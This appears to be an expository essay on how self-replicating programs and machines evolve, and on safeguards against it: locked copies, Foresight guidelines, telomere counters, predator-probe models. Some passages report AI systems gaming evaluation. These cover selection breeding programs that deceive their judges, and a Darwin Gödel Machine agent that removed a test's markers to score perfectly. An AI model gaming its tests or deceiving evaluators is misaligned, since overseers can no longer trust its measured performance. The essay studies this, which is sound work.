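Even when people do have a choice, the program that is fittest today may not win, because long-run success depends on how good a program's descendants are at having successful descendants. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit each, X's line grows to 3 units after one generation and stays there. Y's line has 1, then 2, then 4, so it overtakes X's in the third generation. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor per generation its lineage exponent, which here is 1 for X and 2 for Y.

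### Locked copies

Fitness becomes much more predictable if some programs stop redesigning themselves. Harris calls a copy "locked" if it has the same fitness as the original and can produce only further copies of itself. Suppose every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of leaving a locked copy, and no reachable program has a fitness above some finite limit. Let *f*\* be the highest value that reachable programs attain or approach. Average fitness then converges to *f*\*, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. The proof goes roughly like this:

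1. Pick a level *a* slightly below *f*\*. Some reachable program has a fitness above *a*, and so do its locked copies.
2. That locked line grows by a factor of more than *a* in every generation, and none of its offspring are worse.
3. Now consider all programs outside the locked lines with fitness above *a*. Those with a fitness of *a* or less grow by a factor of at most *a*.
4. The others are unlocked programs with a fitness above *a*. At least a fraction η of their offspring are locked copies, which join the fit locked lines. What stays outside grows by a factor of at most (1 − η)*f*\*, which is less than *a* if *a* is close enough to *f*\*.
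5. The locked lines with fitness above *a* therefore take over. Because this works for every *a* close to *f*\*, fitness concentrates there.

The population that results consists almost entirely of exact copiers, although redesign produced the fitness they preserve.

Harris proves that under a weaker safeguard, where each program has a fixed chance of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, long-run growth cannot drop below η*f*\*, but average fitness may fluctuate forever. Without the limit on fitness, each new fittest program might outgrow all the locked copies made before it, while most of its own offspring were useless. A large share of the population could then repeatedly have low fitness, even as the average kept reaching new highs.

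Exact copying can strengthen selection. Suppose, for example, that every program is either good or poor. People give a good program enough computing power for two offspring and a poor one enough for one. Any redesigned offspring has a 20% chance of being good, whatever its parent was like.

If all offspring are redesigns, 20% of each generation is good and average fitness stays at 1.2. Good programs are a fifth of the parents and produce a third of the offspring, but those offspring are no more likely to be good than the rest. The selection term raises the share of good programs by about 13 percentage points, and the transmission term lowers it by the same amount.

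Now suppose that one in ten offspring of every program is a locked copy, and the other nine are redesigns as before.

| Generation | Good programs, all redesigned | Good programs, one in ten locked | Average fitness with locking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 20% | 24% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 20% | 39% | 1.39 |
| 6 | 20% | 62% | 1.62 |
| 8 | 20% | 83% | 1.83 |
| 10 | 20% | 94% | 1.94 |

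Locked copies of good programs double every generation, while the unlocked part of the population grows by only 8%. A much smaller chance of locking would only delay the takeover. If one in a thousand offspring were locked, locked good programs would still reach half the population after about 15 generations.

Exact copying could not have achieved this alone, because it only keeps the population from losing good programs that redesign has already produced. If a redesign later produced a program with three offspring, its locked copies would spread in the same way. A developer who keeps an old model and goes on using it when the new one is worse gets some of the same benefit.

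Stronger selection is good only if people select for the right thing. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of a program's real usefulness and its success at deceiving the people who judge it. If locking holds and programs can approach the maximum of both at once, the population evolves towards both maxima. The proof doesn't assume that programs want anything. Programs that happen to mislead their evaluators get more computing power, and exact copies preserve whatever misled the evaluators. This undercuts Boudry and Friederich's reply that deception presupposes selfishness, since the breeders they describe could produce deceptive systems just by preferring the ones that look best.

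Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests, without human judgement. Programs might still score well without being useful, but they would not be rewarded for fooling people. The model does not allow programs to communicate, respond to one another or merge. Merging is common enough in real AI development that a tree may not be the right way to represent its history.

### Learning and directed search

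Harris's model does not say how fast such populations would improve. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a paper from November, compare the speed of three kinds of change. Individuals in their model choose between two actions. In each generation one action succeeds for everyone who chose it, and the others leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60% of the time, a line of descent grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose that action. (A line whose members all made the same choice would die out the first time it failed.)

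At the start, the chance that the first action succeeds rises permanently from 40% to 60%. Nearly everyone still follows the old 40% rule, but one individual in 10,000 follows the new 60% rule, which its descendants inherit exactly. Lo and Zhao measure how many generations it takes for the growth the population loses through outdated behaviour to fall to 1% of its initial value.

| Kind of change | What happens to the outdated line | Counterpart in AI | Generations |
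|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It keeps the old rule and dwindles | Selection among existing models | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It also learns, closing 10% of the gap each generation, and passes this on | Later models inherit learned improvements | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It also tries a variant that closes up to half the gap, then learns | Agents choose how many modifications to try | 6.2 |

Lo and Zhao leave mutation out, so selection in the Darwinian population, as in the mixed pond, can only change the proportions of the two exact copiers present at the start. The population adapts slowly because the better type is rare at first. With learning, the outdated line can improve without that type. A population of perfectly accurate copiers can therefore adapt even if no member has the right behaviour at first, provided that its members learn and their offspring inherit what they learned.

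Learning can slow adaptation. When it closes only 1% of the gap in each generation, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone. As the outdated line slowly improves, the better line loses its advantage and spreads more slowly. Trying more variants always helps in this model, but each additional variant helps less. Ten variants per generation reduce the agent-directed time only from 6.2 generations to 3.9, because no single variant can close more than half the gap.

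These numbers come from assumptions that favour learning and search, namely that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always picks the best one. Lo and Zhao also examine the case where the evaluator has the wrong target. The agents then approach the wrong behaviour as quickly as they would have approached the right one, and more variants get them there sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Something like this happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

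Selection can eventually correct such a mistake, because it depends on what actually succeeds, not on the evaluator's opinion. But the correction is slow when the target is only slightly wrong. Suppose the evaluator aims for 55% when the best value is 60%. By Lo and Zhao's formula, a line with the right behaviour grows about 8% faster per generation than a line that kept the old 40% rule, but only about 0.5% faster than the misdirected line. With that 0.5% advantage, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. If no line had the right behaviour at the start, the population would settle on 55% and stay there.

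## Designing replicators that cannot evolve, and the dangers that remain

Unlike AI developers, engineers who would use a self-replicating machine as a cheap factory have no reason to want variation, and since the 1980s they have proposed many ways to prevent it.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The best-known rules come from the Foresight Institute and cover molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with atomic precision. The institute held a workshop on the rules in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and Drexler and Merkle both took part. According to Freitas (2006) in *Molecular Manufacturing*, the draft that the institute published for comment dates from 4 June 2000.

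Its strictest rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It is milder about evolution, which "is discouraged" within a self-replicating manufacturing system. It also says that any replicated information "should be error free", and that builders should discourage mutation, "autonomous and otherwise", outside sealed laboratories. The word "otherwise" presumably covers changes that people make on purpose.

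The guidelines don't specify how many copies "error free" should cover, so builders would have to work out how accurate the copying must be.

Other rules would limit the damage a mutant could do, though they wouldn't prevent mutation. Devices should stop working after a set date, and replicating systems should keep records that let investigators trace them. Control signals should run through the whole device, so that a piece of it can't work alone.

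The guidelines were voluntary. Freitas and Merkle report that the nanotechnology company Zyvex, where both worked, was the first company to support them, and that the physicist Freeman Dyson found them "a bit too cautious". In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of possible standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines. The final law limited the study to whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

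### What each design rule blocks

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it can't survive mutation, can't evolve, and doesn't compete with living things for resources. They rely mainly on two proposals, the broadcast architecture and the vitamin architecture.

Broadcast machines build by following instructions transmitted from a central computer, and they store none themselves. Suppose one dredger receives a command incorrectly and builds an offspring with a deep scoop instead of a shallow one. That offspring receives the same transmissions as all the other dredgers, so it builds offspring with shallow scoops. Copying errors can't build up because no machine copies any instructions. But a mistake in the central computer would reach every machine at once, and a dredger with a short arm could still build others with short arms if it used its own arm to measure theirs. Someone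 who imitated the transmitter might also take control of the machines, which is one reason to encrypt the transmissions.

A vitamin machine needs a part or substance that doesn't exist in nature, so its builders can stop it from replicating by cutting off the supply. This works as well on mutants as on exact copies, unless a mutant can make the vitamin itself or work without it. If either took several changes at once, it would be very unlikely, for the reasons Drexler gave.

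In 2015 Alexis Rovner and colleagues reported testing a version of this in bacteria, using strains of *E. coli* that needed a synthetic amino acid to live. They found no survivors among about 10¹¹ cells deprived of it. That is good evidence for the method, though a population of 10²⁰ would have a billion times as many chances to escape this dependence.

Freitas and Merkle also want machines to reproduce without sex or any other exchange of instructions, as Merkle had recommended in 1989. Exchange lets useful changes from two machines come together in one offspring. Without it, both changes have to occur in the same line. Swapping pieces of tape among dredgers with identical tapes would change nothing, but the rule matters if some errors have already got through or if different models share a territory.

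They would also avoid instructions of variable length, because added digits can take on new functions. They warn that machines are less safe when they can learn from more varied sources or pass more versatile memories to their offspring.

The way an animal grows is another source of evolvability, because a change in the timing of development can produce a different animal that still reproduces. Many frog species have lost the tadpole stage but still develop into functioning adults, and the axolotl, a Mexican salamander, breeds without ever taking its adult form. A machine built from a fixed blueprint lacks this source of evolvability because it has no developmental stages to skip or prolong.

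### Replicators for the Moon

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, apply some of these ideas to a machine that would build copies of itself from lunar rock. They consider six safeguards:

1. Central factories build all the machines, so the machines can't copy themselves.
2. Earth supplies the sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon. Without them the machines can't make several essential materials, including the magnets for their motors.
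3. A depot near the lunar south pole supplies tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid ores.
4. The machines' neural circuits have fixed settings and can't learn.
5. The machines can receive messages but can't send any to one another.
6. Error-correcting codes protect the instructions.

They reject the first because it gives up the exponential growth that makes self-replication attractive. The second and third are equivalent to vitamins. Whether they work depends on the location, since withholding salt would not work on Mars. A growing population would also eventually cause traffic jams at the depots.

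Ellery and Eiben state that any replicator that copies genetic information is subject to Darwinian evolution. They conclude that divergence in a growing population seems inevitable, but by their own numbers it seems avoidable. They would like an error rate of one bit in 10¹⁵ for a population of at most a million machines. Ellery's later design stores the instructions in woven magnetic memory, like that of the Apollo spacecraft. This memory holds about 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so ten million bits would fill four cubic metres, and the instructions could hardly be much longer. A million copies would then contain about 0.01 errors in total, which counts as error-free copying. At one bit in 10⁹, the rate they say space systems routinely achieve, the copies would contain about 10,000 errors.

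Near the end they suggest, more cautiously, that error correction slows evolution but does not stop it, and that errors will appear if the population outgrows its limit. Keeping the population within that limit is therefore as important as the error-correcting code.

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a way to enforce it, borrowed from telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that get shorter each time a cell divides. Human cells usually stop dividing after about 50 divisions. Each lunar machine would have a tail of blank memory cells:

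1. Before reproducing, a machine physically removes one cell from its tail.
2. It builds two offspring, with tails as short as its own now is.
3. A machine with no cells left can't reproduce.

The population triples each generation because the parent survives alongside two offspring. Thirteen cells therefore allow 3¹³ machines, or about 1.6 million. Ellery prefers removing a physical cell to changing a number in memory because removal is more robust. But he warns that cancers get around the biological counter, most by switching on an enzyme that lengthens telomeres again. A machine that cannot lengthen its own tail could not escape its limit this way, though it might still build an offspring with too long a tail.

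Most of these safeguards exist only on paper, at least for self-replicating machines:

| Safeguard | State of testing |
|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Routine in spacecraft |
| Dependence on a supplied substance | Tested in bacteria |
| Fixed neural circuits | A two-neuron circuit steered a small robot around obstacles |
| Generation counter | Works in cells, with failures; a proposal for machines |
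| Broadcast instructions | A proposal for replicators |
| Withholding salt or metals on the Moon | A proposal |

There is also no complete machine to test them on. By 2022, Ellery's group had demonstrated 3D-printed electric motors but not yet active computing parts. *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication* (Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues, 2025) also deals with components, namely moving parts and magnetic memory.

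### Whether exact copying would last

Checking takes time and material, so a machine that skips it might reproduce faster. Encryption has a similar drawback, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post about nanodevices doubted that builders would accept such handicaps for long. He wrote that an encrypted machine can't adapt to pathogens or a changing environment, and that most bacteria are harmless even though they have no such restrictions.

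Suppose checking takes 1% of a dredger's time, and an unchecked copier alters one tape in a thousand. Even if every alteration is fatal, a dredger that doesn't check loses only 0.1% of its offspring and has time to make about 1% more. With this 0.9% advantage, dredgers that don't check would grow from one in a billion to half the population in about 2,300 generations, provided that new machines kept replacing old ones. If checking took only 0.01% of the time, dredgers that check would have the advantage.

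But selection can't favour a variant that doesn't exist, and with a long enough hash and a reliable checker, copying errors would almost certainly never produce an unchecked dredger that still works. Such a dredger is much more likely to come from a rival company that leaves out the check to save 1%.

Selection would also do little to maintain extreme accuracy if less accurate variants appeared. A 32-bit checksum reduces losses from one copy in a thousand to about one in four trillion, and a 256-bit hash could prevent at most that remaining loss. In a population of less than a few trillion, chance would outweigh this advantage, and a line that had reverted to the 32-bit checksum could spread by luck.

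The geneticist Michael Lynch uses similar reasoning to explain why organisms still mutate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favours accurate copying, but each improvement in accuracy helps less than the one before. Eventually the next improvement helps too little for selection to favour it in a population of that size. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. It fits the observation that species with larger populations tend to have lower mutation rates per base.

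Selection for speed can also make copying less accurate. In 2018 William Fitzsimmons and colleagues studied a poliovirus variant with an unusually accurate copying enzyme and found that it replicated more slowly than the normal virus. When they selected for faster replication, the virus lost some of its accuracy. They concluded that high mutation rates in such viruses may be a by-product of selection for speed.

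Accuracy can also decline because errors are occasionally useful. The biologist Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* growing since 1988. Within 10,000 generations, three of them had developed defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates up to about a hundredfold. Bacteria with a broken repair gene produce more mutations, and when one of these is beneficial, the broken gene spreads with it. In one of these populations, later mutations partly restored accuracy. Ellery describes a similar process in tumours, where cells that have lost a repair system can mutate a hundred to a thousand times as fast as normal cells.

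All these organisms were already mutating when their accuracy changed, so they are a poor guide to whether error-free copying would break down by itself, but a better one to what might happen once it had failed. A line of dredgers that lost its checker might not regain it, and might do well enough to replace the others.

### Runaway growth without evolution

An exact copier can be dangerous without any such breach. Dneprov's crabs, for example, would have stripped their island even if they had copied themselves perfectly.

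Freitas and Merkle recall *Autofac*, a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick. Automatic factories have taken over production during a war, and the survivors can't tell them that it has ended. Each factory keeps to its own area, but the network has no overall limit and goes on consuming the planet's minerals. The factories are dangerous without mutating, because they are doing what their builders designed them to do.

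Drexler gave a more technical warning in 1986, which Freitas and Merkle quote. He imagined artificial "plants" with leaves as efficient as solar cells, which could crowd out real plants, and tough artificial "bacteria" that could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Even if these machines copied themselves exactly, they would still be displacing living competitors, which is selection among existing types, one of them manufactured.

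Exact copying might even make a harmful machine more reliable. A checksum protects a weapon's instructions as well as a factory's, so it prevents mutations that would have disabled some of the weapons.

Uncontrolled growth may at least be easy to detect. Ellery and Eiben cite an estimate by Freitas that runaway replication on Earth would produce enough waste heat to warm the planet by at least 4°C within two years. Detection would have to come much earlier to be useful, because most of the growth happens in the last few doublings.

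Self-replication is also a poor measure of danger, according to the Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk*. It compares two desktop factories. One makes tiny building blocks from acetylene and assembles them into products. The other only assembles ready-made blocks, and is so simple that it could probably assemble a copy of itself. The first would need perhaps a hundred times as much machinery to copy itself, but it would be far more useful to a hostile government trying to acquire the technology. This is a good argument about misuse but a less convincing one about accidents, because the ability to multiply determines how far one mistake can spread. Even so, the second factory would stop when its supply of blocks ran out.

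### One broken shut-off

A replicator can become dangerous with almost no evolution. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post gives the example of nanomachines meant to replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If one mutates so that its offspring lack a working circuit, its line can keep growing exponentially after a single step of selection.

Ellery's counter would be such a shut-off. Suppose all but one of 1.6 million lunar machines have used up their tails, and an error in the remaining machine's instructions gives every offspring a full tail. After 13 more generations, its descendants outnumber all the other machines. If each weighed ten pounds and nothing else ran short, they would outweigh the Moon within 47 generations. This is natural selection without cumulative adaptation, because the mutant has only lost its shut-off.

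Breaking a part is usually easier than improving one, so Drexler's argument about coordinated changes gives little protection against a mutation that disables the shut-off. The exception is if designers make the machine stop working altogether when its shut-off breaks. Accurate copying helps because the mutation has to occur at least once. With the ten-million-bit tape and the better error rate, the chance of any error among a million copies was about 1%, and only a small fraction of errors would disable the counter.

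It also matters whether offspring inherit the fault. Suppose the tool that removes cells from the tail jams in one machine when four cells are left. The machine keeps building two offspring per generation, each with four cells and a working tool, and each of those can give rise to 81 machines. The population then grows steadily, by up to 162 machines per generation, which is a nuisance. If a jammed tool also builds jammed tools, the growth is exponential, even though every tape is correct. If someone on Earth controls the machines' supply of salt, they can stop both kinds of growth by cutting it off.

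### Probes that prey on other probes

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that self-replicating space probes might mutate into predators that consume other probes. This could explain why we have not seen any. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with equations that ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Let *x* be the number of ordinary probes around a star and *y* the number of predators, both in thousands, with time in millions of years. Leaving out travel between stars, the numbers change at the rates

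d*x*/d*t* = *bx*(1 − *x*/*K*) − *hxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *exy* − *my*

Here *b* is the growth rate of the prey, *K* the number that local resources can support, and *h* the rate at which predators destroy them. Predators multiply at a rate *e* for each thousand prey and die at a rate *m*. Forgan's basic values are *b* = 0.6, *K* = 20, *h* = 1.333, *e* = 1 and *m* = 1.

He placed 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star and let them spread through a network of 500 stars. When every star had the same parameter values, the populations rose and fell before settling. In the equations, the predator population is steady when *x* = *m*/*e* = 1, and the prey population is steady when *y* is about 0.43. Each star therefore ends up with about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, instead of the 20,000 prey it could support. When very few probes travelled between stars, the network took 200 to 400 million years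 to settle. When prey grew at different rates around different stars, the total populations kept oscillating.

Forgan concludes that predators would not make probes rare enough to explain their absence. His model supports this for the values he chose, but the final number of prey depends on *m*/*e*. His main runs varied the growth rate, the local limit and the rate of travel, which do not affect that ratio. If predators lived a thousand times as long, the same equations would leave about one prey probe per star.

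*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* changes a different assumption of Forgan's, that predators starve without prey. Chen, Ni and Ong think a mutant would probably keep the ability to use ordinary raw materials, so they let predators multiply without hunting. In their main example, predators reproduce at a rate of 0.95 on raw materials and die at a rate of 0.2, so they increase even without prey. The original probes decline whenever there are more than about two predators. If there are 300 of each at the start, the originals die out, and the predators then spread about as fast as the originals would have. This happens even if the mutation occurs only once.

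Their model has no stars or distances, which probably makes the extinction too easy. Wiley points out that predators would have to catch probes moving outward at full speed. Predators must also stop to replicate, and even a faster predator could chase the prey in only one direction at a time. He compares the original probes to a colony of bacteria spreading across a dish, and the predators to a smaller colony that starts later inside it. The originals at the frontier could stay ahead until they ran out of new stars.

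Chen and colleagues also advise against designing a probe to stop gathering material when it no longer recognises other probes as its own kind. They argue that linking recognition to gathering makes it more likely that one mutation will affect both and produce a predator that eats only the original probes. The total population might then stop growing. They prefer mutants that eat everything, since these would at least keep spreading through the galaxy. That makes sense if the goal is to fill the galaxy with probes of any kind, but a builder who feared mutants would want the opposite.

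None of these models calculates how likely a first predator is to appear. Forgan puts predators in at the start, and Chen and colleagues choose a mutation rate for illustration. If copying were error-free, predators could not arise by mutation, but Chen and colleagues mention that probes from different civilisations might still treat one another as raw material.

### Deliberate release and modification

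People could also release a dangerous replicator on purpose. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which lists five things that runaway nanomachines would need in one small package: a way to move, a protective shell, a full set of instructions with a computer to read them, the chemistry to break down whatever they find, and the tools to build copies. A nanofactory needs only some of these, and its tools would be useless if unplugged. The center therefore sees "absolutely no risk" that developing such factories would accidentally create runaway machines. That is reasonable for these factories, but it does not apply to machines deliberately designed to roam.

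The center worries more about hobbyists. People who write computer viruses often publish the code without releasing the virus, and less skilled people ("script kiddies") download it and set it loose. In 2004 the journalist Clive Thompson visited an Austrian programmer who had put a virus generator on his website. Thompson typed in a name, ticked a few boxes to choose what the program would destroy, and had a working virus. If people could do the same with physical replicators, the machines would vary even if each one copied itself exactly. Each new design released would add a type, and the types that spread best would become common, much as the better type does in the mixed pond.

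The Foresight Institute recommended encrypted instructions partly to discourage this kind of piracy. Encryption would stop someone who could read the tape but didn't have the key. But a machine that builds offspring from an encrypted tape must carry the means to decrypt it, and a skilled person might take the machine apart and find the key. A digital signature would avoid this weakness, because a machine can check a signature without holding the key needed to create one. But someone who could build a new machine from scratch could still leave out the check.

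The institute later moved away from self-replicating machines altogether. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, argues that manufacturing does not need them, since factories can use specialised tools that build products but cannot copy themselves. He also concedes that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most built-in controls, or engineer a replicator as a weapon.

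Freitas favours banning the most dangerous types of replicator and regulating the rest. In 2000 he called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate by themselves. He opposes a ban on all research because it would mainly stop responsible groups from developing defences. Jacobstein adds that even if a ban were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% could still build the technology. A ban that effective would be a great success against ordinary weapons, but a single working replicator could be enough to defeat it.

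Defence may itself require replicators. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post from within the institute, reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the move away from them was largely political and that people would still need them to fight malicious ones. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and critic of nanotechnology, thought such a defence so dangerous that he couldn't imagine anyone using it. Jacobstein accepts that attackers might turn a defence system against its owners, and expects each side to keep redesigning its machines in response to the other's. Even if every machine copied itself perfectly, people trying to make their machines harder to stop would keep adding new types to the population.
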